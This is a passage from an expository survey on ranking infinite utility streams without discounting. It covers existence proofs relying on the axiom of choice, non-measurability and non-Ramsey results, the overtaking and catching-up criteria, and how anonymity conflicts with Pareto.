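The relation does not rank a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because after any finite reordering each is still ahead of the other in infinitely many periods. Suppose the agent ranks a above b. By transitivity, the agent must then rank u above v whenever u is at least as good as a and b is at least as good as v. This cannot conflict with an earlier ranking. A conflict would require v to be already at least as good as u. But then b would be at least as good as v, v as u, and u as a, so the agent would already have ranked b against a.

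One can therefore always add one more pair. But there are too many undecided pairs to list as the first, the second, the third and so on, so the agent cannot work through them in order. Svensson instead relied on a lemma that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930, which states that every ranking with gaps extends to one without gaps. (Kenneth Arrow's version of the lemma, which Bossert and colleagues use, also preserves ties.) The usual proof considers all possible extensions at once and uses Zorn's lemma to show that at least one is maximal, meaning that it cannot be extended further. A maximal extension must be complete, because otherwise there would be another pair to add.

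Using Zorn's lemma means relying on the axiom of choice, since the two are equivalent. Under this axiom, every family of non-empty sets, however large, has a function that picks one member from each set, but the axiom gives no rule for picking.

The two axioms decide almost no pairs of random streams, so this proof relies on Szpilrajn's lemma to rank nearly all of them. If every entry in two streams is set to 0 or 1 by a separate toss of a fair coin, then with probability 1 each stream is ahead of the other in infinitely many periods, and neither dominates after any finite reordering. Zame notes that the same is true of entries drawn at random between 0 and 1.

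The method also works with further ethical axioms. For example, Bossert and colleagues add a preference for transfers that narrow the gap between two generations, so that (2, 2, rest) ranks above (3, 1, rest). They check that the combined rankings contain no cycle, then use the lemma to extend them to a complete ranking.

### What "cannot be written down" means

In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity. Proving this requires a definition of "explicit description".

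Most mathematics rests on the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, usually with the axiom of choice. The axiom of dependent choice is much weaker than the axiom of choice. It allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the earlier ones. According to Zame, almost all of formal economics and all of classical analysis can be done with the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice. One reading of the conjecture is therefore that these axioms do not prove that a patient ranking exists.

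Logicians show that axioms do not prove a statement by finding a model, a mathematical universe in which the axioms are true and the statement is false. Hyperbolic geometry, for example, is a model in which Euclid's other axioms are true and the parallel postulate is false. The relevant model here concerns measurable sets. The outer measure of a set of streams is the smallest probability of any well-behaved (Borel) set that contains it, and its inner measure is the largest probability of any Borel set inside it. If the two are equal, the set is measurable and their common value is its probability. The axiom of choice implies that some sets are not measurable. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model in which the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice are true and every set of real numbers is measurable.

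If every complete patient ranking involves a set that is not measurable, then Solovay's model contains no such ranking. This is what Zame proved.

### Why a patient ranking is not measurable

If fair coin tosses determine whether each entry of two streams x and y is zero or one, and the agent's ranking is measurable, then the probability that the agent prefers x to y is well defined. For an agent who discounts, this probability is 1/2.

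For a patient agent, the probability of preferring one random stream, x, to another, y, must be 0 or 1. For a fixed x, finite anonymity implies that reordering finitely many entries of y does not change whether the agent prefers x to y. The Hewitt–Savage zero-one law states that if the entries are independent and follow the same distribution, any event unaffected by such reordering has probability 0 or 1. The agent therefore prefers each x to almost every stream or to almost none. Which of these holds for x is also unaffected by reordering finitely many of its entries, so the law applies again, and the agent prefers x to y with probability 0 or 1. Probability 1 is impossible, because by symmetry the agent would also prefer y to x with probability 1. The probability is therefore 0, and since the ranking is complete, almost all pairs tie.

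This contradicts Strong Pareto. If almost all pairs tie, some stream z ties with almost every stream. Flipping the first entry of every stream, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, leaves all probabilities unchanged, so almost every stream still ties with z after its first entry is flipped. Some stream therefore ties with z both before and after the flip, and so ties with its own flipped version. But the two versions differ only in the first period, so Strong Pareto ranks the one that starts with 1 strictly higher.

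When utility can take any value from 0 to 1, Zame needs only weak Pareto. If each entry is drawn at random from that interval, then, as before, some stream z ties with almost every stream. The probability is about 0.69 that a random stream's first entry is at most 3/4, its second at most 15/16, its third at most 63/64, and so on. Raising the first entry of each such stream by 1/8, the second by 1/32, the third by 1/128, and so on keeps every entry below 1 and makes the stream better in every period. A stream that tied with z is therefore better than z after the increases. Because these increases preserve probabilities, the streams better than z have probability at least about 0.69, which is impossible if almost every stream ties with z.

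Explicit patient rankings avoid the contradiction because they allow the ties. Petri's long-run average gives almost every sequence of coin tosses the same value, 1/2, and stays the same if only the first period's utility changes.

Zame's first conclusion was that the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice neither prove nor refute that a complete patient ranking exists. They don't prove it because they hold in Solovay's model, where every set of real numbers is measurable. A complete patient ranking is not measurable, and interleaving the digits of two streams turns the pair into a single number, so such a ranking would yield a set of real numbers that is not measurable. The axioms don't refute it because Svensson's proof shows that a complete patient ranking exists if the axiom of choice is true.

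Nobody can write down a formula and prove from the usual axioms, including the axiom of choice, that it defines a complete ranking with Pareto and finite anonymity. This follows from another model Solovay built, in which the axiom of choice is true but every definable set of real numbers is measurable. A set or ranking is definable if a formula of set theory picks it out, where the formula may mention a particular real number and ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite.

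This is slightly weaker than saying that no formula defines one. Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility is consistent with the usual axioms if they are consistent, and it implies that a particular formula arranges all streams in a transfinite list. Settling the undecided pairs in the order of the list would then produce a definable ranking. But most set theorists do not accept this axiom, and without it nobody can prove that the formula works.

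### A mistaken theorem and its correction

Zame's article opens with a broader claim that assumes neither completeness nor measurability. The claim is that for any strict preference satisfying finite anonymity, the pairs that the agent does not strictly rank have outer measure 1. Even a ranking obtained from the axiom of choice would then be extremely indecisive.

In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) showed that this claim is false by slightly modifying Svensson's proof. They treat a stream and all its finite reorderings as a single item, and rank one item above another if some stream in the first dominates some stream in the second. They then extend this partial ranking to a complete one in which two streams tie only if one is a finite reordering of the other. (The version of the extension lemma that Svensson used may create additional ties.)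 A given stream has only countably many finite reorderings, and a random stream matches each of them with probability 0. The agent therefore strictly ranks almost all pairs, while satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

The zero-one law shows that the set of pairs in which the agent prefers x has inner measure 0, as does the set in which the agent prefers y. Zame wrongly concluded that the union of the two sets also has inner measure 0. A set and its complement can both have inner measure 0 even though their union contains everything, and this is almost what happens in the counterexample.

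The other theorems still hold because their proofs assume, for contradiction, that the ranking is measurable. For measurable sets, inner measure equals probability, and the union of two sets of probability 0 has probability 0. So a measurable preference that satisfies finite anonymity strictly ranks almost no pairs, whether or not it is complete.

In their correction to Zame's article, Greinecker and Nielsen point out that the set of pairs (x, y) in which the agent prefers x to y has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, so it is as far from measurable as a set can be. The agent almost surely strictly prefers one of two random streams, but the probability that it prefers the first is undefined. This would be a problem for an agent who must choose under uncertainty, even if someone could describe the ranking.

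### Other routes to the same conclusion

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar result without probability. He used a theorem that Ramsey published in 1928, which says that if one colours every pair of dates red or blue, some infinite set of dates has all its pairs the same colour. The corresponding statement can fail if one colours infinite sets of dates instead of pairs. A collection of infinite sets is non-Ramsey if every infinite set of dates has both an infinite subset in the collection and one outside it. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that Solovay's first model has no such collection.

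Lauwers derives one from any complete ranking of streams of zeros and ones that satisfies finite anonymity and infinite Pareto. Each infinite set of dates n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < ... defines two streams. The odd stream has a 1 from n₁ until just before n₂, from n₃ until just before n₄, and so on. The even stream has a 1 from n₂ until just before n₃, from n₄ until just before n₅, and so on. For example, the dates 1, 3, 4, 6, ... give an odd stream that begins (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...) and an even stream that begins (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...). The set of dates belongs to the collection if the agent prefers the even stream.

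Removing dates can always change the verdict:

- If the agent prefers the even stream, remove n₁. The old even stream becomes the new odd stream, and the new even stream is the old odd stream without its first block of ones. The agent now prefers the odd stream.
- If the agent prefers the odd stream, removing n₁ again makes the streams change roles, but the loss of the first block might matter. To make up for it, remove enough of the dates from n₄ onwards, in neighbouring pairs, to give the new even stream as many additional ones as it lost. By finite anonymity, it does not matter that they come later. The agent now prefers the even stream.
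- If the two streams tie, remove n₃ and n₄, n₇ and n₈, and so on. The even stream gains infinitely many ones and the odd stream loses infinitely many, so by infinite Pareto the agent prefers the even stream.

Every infinite set of dates therefore has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it, so the collection is non-Ramsey. For streams of zeros and ones, this result is stronger than Zame's, which requires strong Pareto in that case. When utility ranges from 0 to 1, Zame's result is stronger because it needs only weak Pareto.

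Ram Sewak Dubey showed in 2011 that weak Pareto also leads to a non-Ramsey set if Y contains a copy of the integers. Dubey and Laguzzi's October 2026 paper uses this to show that all complete rankings with almost weak Pareto and finite anonymity are non-constructive for every Y on which their explicit score is unavailable. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* proves the same for density-one Pareto whenever Y is infinite, and Dubey and colleagues derive a non-Ramsey set from upper asymptotic Pareto even when Y has only two levels. So for each of the Pareto axioms from strong to weak, the patient agent has either an explicit score or no explicit complete ranking. None of these axioms allows a patient equivalent of the dictionary ranking, which is explicit even where it has no score.

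*Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi 2020; journal version 2023) also shows that a complete ranking of streams of zeros and ones with finite anonymity and infinite Pareto yields a set without the Baire property. A set has this property if it differs from an open set only by a meagre set, meaning one that is topologically negligible.

The addition lets the argument rest on a weaker assumption. Solovay's construction assumes the consistency of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the usual axioms cannot prove it exists. Greinecker and Nielsen explain that Saharon Shelah showed in 1984, without assuming such a cardinal, that dependent choice is compatible with every set of real numbers having the Baire property. So if ordinary set theory is consistent, dependent choice is not enough to prove that a patient ranking exists.

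Dubey and Laguzzi also proved that the converse implications fail. They describe a model that contains non-measurable, non-Ramsey and non-Baire sets but no complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and infinite Pareto. Proving that such a ranking exists therefore requires more of the axiom of choice than proving that these sets exist.

### Does a ranking have to be explicit?

In his 2014 survey, Lauwers argues that non-constructive mathematics has no place in deciding how to evaluate policies for the distant future. He considers this a normative question, to be discussed using only well-defined criteria that someone can construct. He says Svensson's proof "contributes almost nothing" to the question of how to order streams. In the earlier paper, Lauwers repeats the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of a non-constructive proof to the news that a treasure exists somewhere, and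 adds that in this case we also know nobody will ever find it. A well-known proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem also showed that a point exists without locating it, but mathematicians later found algorithms that do. The theorems about patient rankings rule out a similar improvement.

This is convincing as a claim about policy. A planner who must choose between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) cannot use Svensson's theorem to decide, because some complete patient rankings favour the first stream and others favour the second.

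Whether an agent's preferences can be coherent is a different question, and the existence of a complete patient ranking is enough to answer it. Bossert and colleagues regard continuity and real-valued representation as technical requirements without ethical content, and they find it encouraging that attractive rankings exist once one drops them. Part of the answer doesn't depend on the axiom of choice. Incoherent preferences are usually criticized for leading the agent round a cycle of finitely many choices, and the argument about sums shows that strong Pareto and finite anonymity never produce such a cycle. The axiom of choice is needed only to rank all the remaining pairs at once.

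A complete patient ranking can be defined for all streams of zeros and ones that some computer program can generate entry by entry. The programs can be listed, so the pairs of streams can be listed too. We go through the pairs in order, and whenever strong Pareto, finite anonymity and our earlier choices leave a pair undecided, we rank the stream with the earlier program higher. The resulting ranking is complete and satisfies both conditions. It can also be represented by a real-valued score, like every complete ranking of a countable set. No program could carry out this procedure, since it involves checking infinitely many periods, but a formula defines it. The impossibility theorems do not apply because they need uncountably many streams, and programs can generate almost none of the sequences that coin tosses produce.

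This ranking meets the demand for an explicit description, at least for streams that a program can specify. But the order in which it places (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) depends on which program comes first in the list, and a different list could reverse it. Lauwers' remaining objection is that such choices are arbitrary, because the agent has no reason for them except the wish to have a complete ranking.

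Lauwers recommends accepting gaps in the ranking, which he sees as the natural result of taking an unbiased position. An agent who accepts them can use an explicit partial ranking and leave the other pairs unranked. Dominance after reordering ranks too few pairs for most purposes. For example, it cannot compare (5, 0, 0, 0, ...) with (1, 1, 0, 0, ...), although their totals are 5 and 2. Explicit criteria that compare running totals rank the first stream higher, and if they can compare all of an agent's options, the agent doesn't need the axiom of choice.

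## How much can be ranked without discounting if some pairs are left unranked?

Most explicit criteria for patient agents compare totals by following the running difference between x and y,

Dₙ = (x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + ... + (xₙ − yₙ),

which is how far x is ahead after n periods. The criteria differ in how Dₙ must behave before x counts as better.

### Four criteria

Growth theorists of the 1960s needed such criteria because Ramsey's method left many paths unranked. Lauwers traces the overtaking criterion to papers that Atsumi and von Weizsäcker published in 1965, and Gale proposed a variant in 1967. The utilitarian relation, which ranks the fewest pairs, is more recent and comes from a 2007 paper by Basu and Mitra. From weakest to strongest, the criteria are:

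- Utilitarian relation: x is at least as good as y if Dₙ ≥ 0 at some date n and x is never below y in any later period.
- Overtaking: x is better than y if Dₙ > 0 at every n from some date on, and the two tie if Dₙ = 0 at every n from some date on.
- Catching-up: x is at least as good as y if Dₙ ≥ 0 at every n from some date on. It is better if Dₙ is also positive infinitely often.
- Limit of discounted sums: x is at least as good as y if the discounted difference (x₁ − y₁) + β(x₂ − y₂) + β²(x₃ − y₃) + ... has a lower limit of at least 0 as β approaches 1.

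Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) introduced the last of these in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*. Their names for the others can mislead because they differ from those in the list. They use "overtaking" when Dₙ is eventually never negative, which is the list's condition for catching-up, and "catching-up" for Gale's variant, in which x may stay behind forever as long as its shortfall shrinks to zero.

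Catching-up agrees with overtaking on every pair that overtaking ranks, and overtaking agrees with the utilitarian relation on every pair that the utilitarian relation ranks. All three produce the same ties, and two streams tie only if they coincide after some date and have equal totals up to that date.

Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, show how little the utilitarian relation can do with a pair like

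(1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...).

One stream totals 2 and the other totals 1, but the relation cannot rank them because the stream with the lower total is ahead in every period after the first. Overtaking ranks the stream with the higher total above the other, because Dₙ starts at 2 and falls towards 1 but always stays above it.

### Which axioms lead to which criterion

Basu and Mitra derived the utilitarian relation from strong Pareto, finite anonymity and an axiom called partial unit comparability. Suppose x and y coincide after some date and x is at least as good as y. The axiom then requires that x + a be at least as good as y + a for any stream a. An agent who accepts it can compare gains and losses across periods, but not levels, because the zero point of each period's scale is arbitrary.

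Kamaga and Kojima (2008), in *On the extensions of the infinite-horizon leximin and the overtaking criteria*, report the theorem that a transitive ranking, complete or not, satisfies these three axioms if and only if it agrees with the utilitarian relation on every pair that the utilitarian relation ranks, including ties. The theorem allows utility to be any real number.

The streams (3, 1, rest) and (2, 2, rest) show where the sums come from. Subtracting 2 from the first period and 1 from the second period of each gives (1, 0, rest) and (0, 1, rest), which tie by finite anonymity. Adding the same amounts back preserves the tie, so the agent must be indifferent to any transfer between two periods that leaves the total unchanged.

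Suppose that Dₙ ≥ 0 and that x is never below y after period n. Transfers among the first n periods of x can produce a stream that matches y through period n − 1 and has yₙ + Dₙ in period n. This stream is exactly as good as x and never below y, so x is at least as good as y.

This argument doesn't cover pairs in which each stream is ahead in infinitely many periods. For such pairs, William Brock proposed in 1970 that decisions about infinite programmes should agree with decisions about finite ones once the finite ones are long enough. Asheim and Tungodden (2004), in *Resolving distributional conflicts between generations*, and Basu and Mitra each turned this idea into a pair of axioms. In Basu and Mitra's version, we cut both streams off at date n and fill the rest with zeros.

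Weak consistency requires that x be better than y if the shortened x is better at every n from some date on, and that x and y tie if the shortened streams tie at every n from some date on. Strong consistency requires that x be at least as good as y if the shortened x is at least as good at every n from some date on, and better if the shortened x is also better at infinitely many n.

Shortened streams differ in only finitely many periods, so the agent already ranks them by the sign of Dₙ, and each consistency axiom extends those rankings to the full streams. The rankings that satisfy weak consistency and the other three axioms are exactly those that agree with overtaking wherever overtaking ranks a pair. With strong consistency instead, they are exactly those that agree with catching-up wherever catching-up ranks a pair. Asheim and Tungodden's axioms, which fill the later periods with y's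 values instead of zeros, give the same results. Some of the rankings that satisfy the axioms are complete, but those are non-constructive.

An agent could reasonably accept the first three axioms and still hesitate over consistency. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) and the same stream postponed by one period, (0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...), both add up to 2. But the original's running total is ahead at every date, by 1, then 1/2, then 1/4. Even weak consistency therefore requires the agent to prefer the original, although its lead shrinks to zero in the limit. Gale's variant treats the pair as a tie.

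The choice of horizon axiom can change the result more drastically. *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) combines weak forms of additivity with other consistency conditions on the time horizon and derives the long-run average on a restricted domain. Ranking streams by that average violates strong Pareto.

### Ranking by the worst-off

Nothing so far requires a patient agent to add utilities. Peter Hammond's equity axiom concerns two streams that differ in only two periods. If one stream gives more to the worse-off period and less to the better-off period, without changing which is better off, it must be at least as good as the other stream, however small the gain and however large the loss. This contradicts partial unit comparability, under which a large loss outweighs a small gain.

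With Hammond equity instead, the same method leads to leximin, which compares the lowest entries of two finite lists, then the second-lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on. An agent can apply leximin up to some date and require dominance afterwards, as in the utilitarian relation. Asheim and Tungodden's consistency axioms then give leximin versions of overtaking and catching-up.

The two approaches can disagree completely. Lauwers gives three streams that all end with 0.5 in every period:

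- x brings 0.3 for the first 3,001 periods.
- y brings 0.2 for the first 2,000 periods.
- z brings 0.1 for 1,000 periods and then 0.3 for another 1,000.

The stream x falls short of a constant stream of 0.5 by 600.2 units in total, and y and z each fall short by 600. The utilitarian relation therefore ties y with z and puts x last. Leximin ranks x first, y second and z last, because their lowest entries are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rankings treat all dates equally, so patience alone does not determine how to weigh many small losses against a few large ones.

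### Two pairs of alternating streams

For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the running difference Dₙ is 1, 0, 1, 0, .... It is never negative and is positive at every odd date, so catching-up ranks the first stream higher. Overtaking leaves the pair unranked, because Dₙ keeps returning to zero without staying there. Some economists regard preferring the earlier rewards as a kind of impatience and want the agent to be indifferent. That indifference requires an anonymity axiom that covers infinite reorderings.

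None of the criteria that depend only on the eventual sign of the running difference can rank the streams (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The difference alternates between 1 and −1, so each stream is one unit ahead at every other date. Gale's variant can't rank them either, because neither stream's shortfall shrinks.

Stationarity rules out a strict preference between these two streams. Write y for (0, 2, 0, 2, ...), so that the other stream is (1, y), which is y postponed by one period with a 1 in front. Suppose an agent prefers (1, y) to y. By stationarity the agent also prefers (1, 1, y) to (1, y), and so prefers (1, 1, y) to y. But (1, 1, y) begins with 1, 1 and y begins with 0, 2, and the two streams are the same from then on. The utilitarian relation therefore ranks them as equal, which is a contradiction. A preference for y over (1, y) fails for the same reason. An agent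 who accepts stationarity and Basu and Mitra's three axioms must either leave the pair unranked or call it a tie.

### Letting the discount factor approach one

The limit of discounted sums gives the tie. The discounted difference between (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) is

1 − 2β + 2β² − 2β³ + ... = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

The discounted difference is about 0.05 for β = 0.9 and 0.005 for β = 0.99. Every agent who discounts at a constant rate prefers (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...), but the preference shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the discounted difference is 1/(1 + β), which approaches 1/2, so (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ranks higher.

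Researchers on stochastic games had long let discount factors approach 1 in this way. Jonsson and Voorneveld supplied axioms for the method. Besides strong Pareto, they assume full additivity, meaning that adding the same stream to both x and y never changes their ranking. They also assume a compensation principle, which says that if a stream has a long-run average, postponing it by one period and filling the gap with that average makes it neither better nor worse. The argument about y and (1, y) supports this principle for repeating streams, because (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) has an average of 1 and a stationary agent can be indifferent to the postponement only if the gap is filled with that amount.

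These axioms settle every pair whose difference either has a convergent sum or eventually repeats. The proof is short when the running difference stays bounded and has an average. Let s = (D₁, D₂, D₃, ...) be the running difference, regarded as a stream in its own right. Each entry of x − y is the change in s from one period to the next, so

x − y = s − (0, s).

By additivity, x is at least as good as y exactly when s is at least as good as (0, s). Let m be the average of s. By the compensation principle, s is as good as (m, s), which is at least as good as (0, s) exactly when m ≥ 0. The agent therefore ranks x against y by the average lead over time. This average is 1/2 for the first alternating pair and 0 for the second, which agrees with the limits.

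The table compares the verdicts on the pairs discussed so far.

| Pair of streams | Running difference | Utilitarian relation | Overtaking | Catching-up | Limit of discounted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) and (−1, 1, 1/2, ...) | 2, 3/2, 5/4, ... | Unranked | Left stream better | Left stream better | Left stream better |
| (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) and (0, 1, 1/2, ...) | 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... | Unranked | Left stream better | Left stream better | Tie |
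| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | Unranked | Unranked | Left stream better | Left stream better |
| (1, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) | 1, −1, 1, −1, ... | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Tie |

Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that on bounded streams the limit of discounted sums ranks every pair that catching-up ranks. It never reverses a preference, though it sometimes replaces one with a tie. To do so, it has to violate weak consistency. It satisfies only the milder condition that x is at least as good as y if, for every sufficiently late date, x cut off at that date is at least as good as y cut off at the same date.

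The criterion still leaves some pairs unranked. Let w be a stream that gains one unit in period 4, loses one in period 6, gains one in period 12, loses one in period 24, and so on, with losses at the factorials and gains at twice the factorials. Its running total switches between 0 and 1. Each spell at 0 lasts about as long as everything before it, while the spells at 1 grow ever longer relative to everything before them. As a result, the discounted total keeps moving between 3/4 and 1 as β approaches 1, and the criterion cannot rank w against (0.9, 0, 0, ...) or (0.8, 0, 0, ...).

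### Dependence on the order of dates

All criteria based on running totals count in the order of time, and Asheim and colleagues show that this order can decide the outcome. Overtaking ranks (3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), because the running difference alternates between 3/2 and 1/2. Now rearrange both streams in the same way, moving period 2 to the front, every later even period two places earlier and every odd period two places later. The streams become

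(0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...),

and the running difference is −1, −2, −1/2, −3/2, −1/2, and so on. Overtaking now ranks the other stream higher, although each generation faces the same two utilities as before and has only changed its date.

Asheim and colleagues respond by ranking fewer pairs. In their utilitarian version, x is better than y only if x has the larger total over some finite set of periods and over every finite set that contains it. This leaves the rearranged pair unranked in both orders, but it still ranks (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) above (−1, 1, 1/2, ...), because the first stream's lead of 2 in the first period exceeds all its later losses combined.

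*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) also treats the reliance of overtaking and catching-up on temporal order as a basic conceptual problem. The problem is more serious for a planner than for a single agent, because entries that stand for individual people may have no natural order. A single agent lives through the periods in order, and the running total is what that agent has received so far.

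### What catching-up keeps of Koopmans' postulates

Adding the same first period to two streams changes their running difference from D₁, D₂, D₃, ... to 0, D₁, D₂, .... This does not affect whether the difference is eventually non-negative, so catching-up satisfies stationarity. It also satisfies separability, because common entries cancel. Strong Pareto makes it sensitive to the first period, and if utility lies between 0 and 1, the stream of all ones is the best and the stream of all zeros is the worst.

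The remaining assumptions are completeness and continuity, which Koopmans made when he gave every stream a value V. The preferences of an agent who uses catching-up satisfy neither. This agent compares streams without assigning them values, so the constant-stream equation that ruled out β = 1 does not apply.

The limit of discounted sums is also stationary, because adding the same first period to two streams multiplies their discounted difference by β, which approaches 1.

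### How much do the gaps matter?

If fair coins determine all the entries of two streams, the difference between their running totals is a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall. With probability 1 it is positive infinitely often and negative infinitely often, so catching-up leaves almost every such pair unranked.

This overstates the problem, because the two streams come from the same process and neither has a systematic advantage. Suppose instead that one stream brings a reward with probability 0.51 in each period and the other with probability 0.5. The running difference then grows by one unit every hundred periods on average, and with probability 1 it eventually stays positive, so catching-up ranks almost every such pair correctly.

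A ranking can leave many pairs of options unranked and still identify a best choice, as long as one option is at least as good as each of the others. Kamaga and Kojima note that Basu and Mitra found a class of economic models in which the utilitarian relation alone identifies a unique best path.

Still, an agent will sometimes face options that its criterion cannot rank, and the main argument that this is irrational is a money pump. An agent who uses catching-up holds x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and is offered y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) in exchange, for a fee of 0.1 units of first-period utility. Even after the fee is subtracted from y, the running difference between the streams changes sign forever, so the agent has no preference between them and can accept without violating its preferences. It can then exchange back for another 0.1 in the same way, which leaves it with x minus 0.2, a stream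 it ranks below the original x. The exchanges can go on without limit, because the two streams remain unranked as long as the fees taken from them differ by less than one unit.

An agent with cyclic preferences prefers each exchange and so has a reason to make it. Here, with some pairs unranked, the agent may make each exchange but could also decline. But a defender of completeness can reply that rational preferences should not even permit a sure loss.

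In this example the agent can rank x and y, but stationarity allows only a tie. An agent who regards them as equal will refuse to give up 0.1 to switch, so the limit of discounted sums protects the agent from this pump. It does not protect against every pump. Because it leaves w unranked against both (0.9, 0, 0, ...) and (0.8, 0, 0, ...), an agent who uses it may exchange the first for w and then w for the second, losing 0.1.

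The agent can protect itself by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. After exchanging (0.9, 0, 0, ...) for w, for example, it refuses (0.8, 0, 0, ...) and keeps w. If the agent can always keep its present stream, it can always follow this rule, and it never ends up with something worse than it had before. If it cannot always keep its present stream but knows its choices in advance, it can choose among whole plans. When there are finitely many plans, at least one is not worse than any other, because strict preferences have no cycles, and the agent can carry out that plan.

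The drawback is that the past affects what the agent does. Someone who has held w from the start may exchange it for (0.8, 0, 0, ...), but someone who gave up (0.9, 0, 0, ...) to get it may not, although both have the same preferences and the same options. Critics object that a rational agent should consider only future outcomes. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the rule never makes the agent choose against a preference. The rule applies only when the preferences leave the choice open, and the agent can then treat its earlier exchange as a decision that w is at least as good as (0.9, 0, 0, ...) and abide by what follows from it. This fills gaps in the preferences much as Szpilrajn's lemma does, but it does not need the axiom of choice, because the agent has to settle only the pairs it meets.

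## How much reordering of time can a patient agent ignore?

Finite anonymity requires indifference only to reorderings that move finitely many periods, so it permits some preferences that hardly look impartial. Suppose one stream brings a reward only in every millionth period, while another brings a reward in all other periods. Neither dominates the other after a finite reordering, so some complete patient rankings prefer the stream with the rare rewards. Catching-up prefers the stream with the frequent rewards, but it still ranks a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), although both reward every other period.

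The obvious repair is strong anonymity, which requires indifference between streams that differ by any reordering, including one that moves infinitely many periods.

### Why the agent cannot ignore every reordering

Strong anonymity contradicts strong Pareto, and two modest reorderings are enough to prove it. In the odd swap, each odd period trades places with the next one, so 1 trades with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. In the even swap, period 1 stays where it is and each even period trades places with the next, so 2 trades with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. Applying the even swap to a, and then the odd swap to the result, gives

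(1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) → (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) → (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

The last stream is the same as *a* but with an extra 1 in period 2. Strong anonymity makes it exactly as good as *a*, but strong Pareto makes it better. The proof needs only two utility levels and does not assume a complete ranking. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, the philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman credit the result to Luc Van Liedekerke, who published it in 1995.

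The extra reward comes from the far future. The reward in period 1 moves to period 2, every other reward moves two periods earlier, and the zeros move later to make room. Over a finite horizon, this would leave the last periods short of rewards, but an infinite stream has no last period.

If we repeat the combined reordering, the entry that starts in period 5 passes through periods 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and never returns. Lauwers (2009) proved in *Ordering infinite utility streams: maximal anonymity* that a reordering can turn a stream into a better one, in the sense of strong Pareto, exactly when repeating it leaves some entry never returning to its original period. If every entry eventually returns, the reordering only moves entries around finite loops, and the total in each loop stays the same. If some entry never returns, we can put a 1 in each period on its path up to some point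 and a 0 in each period after that. The reordering then moves every entry on the path one step forward, which adds a 1 and removes none.

Requiring only weak Pareto doesn't always avoid the conflict. The path ..., 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, ... visits every period, so if utility falls at each step along it, moving each utility one step forward raises every entry. Such a stream exists only if Y contains a subset ordered like the integers, as the interval from 0 to 1 does. For these Y, no ranking, even an incomplete one, satisfies both strong anonymity and weak Pareto, whereas combining finite anonymity with weak Pareto rules out only a real-valued score. For every other Y, the midpoint score that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity also satisfies strong anonymity.

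### Which reorderings go together

An agent with strong Pareto can ignore the odd swap or the even swap, since either one, done twice, puts everything back. It cannot ignore both, because indifference is transitive. Mitra and Basu (2007), in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Quasi-Orderings for Infinite Utility Streams*, worked out which reorderings an agent can ignore together. As Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010), in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*, state the theorem, the reorderings that a transitive ranking with strong Pareto ignores must meet two conditions:

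- Each of them, repeated often enough, returns any given entry to its starting period.
- They form a group, meaning that carrying out two of them in a row, or undoing one, gives another reordering that the agent ignores.

Conversely, every group of this kind corresponds to some ranking. The agent can rank x at least as high as y whenever applying some reordering in the group to x gives a stream with at least as high a value as y in every period. When the group contains only the finite reorderings, this ranking is dominance after reordering.

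*Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams* (Adachi, Cato and Kamaga, 2014) replaces transitivity with three weaker coherence requirements. Each allows the group condition to be relaxed, but repeating a permitted reordering must still bring every entry back to its original position.

The best-known group beyond the finite reorderings consists of the fixed-step reorderings, which shuffle periods only within blocks of equal length, such as the months within each year. The block length can be any finite number of periods. Combining a reordering in blocks of 4 with one in blocks of 6 gives a reordering in blocks of 12, so the group condition holds. The odd swap is fixed-step, with blocks of length 2, so a and b tie. The even swap is not fixed-step, because some of its pairs straddle two blocks whatever length we choose. An agent with fixed-step anonymity treats these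 two very similar reorderings differently only because the blocks start at period 1.

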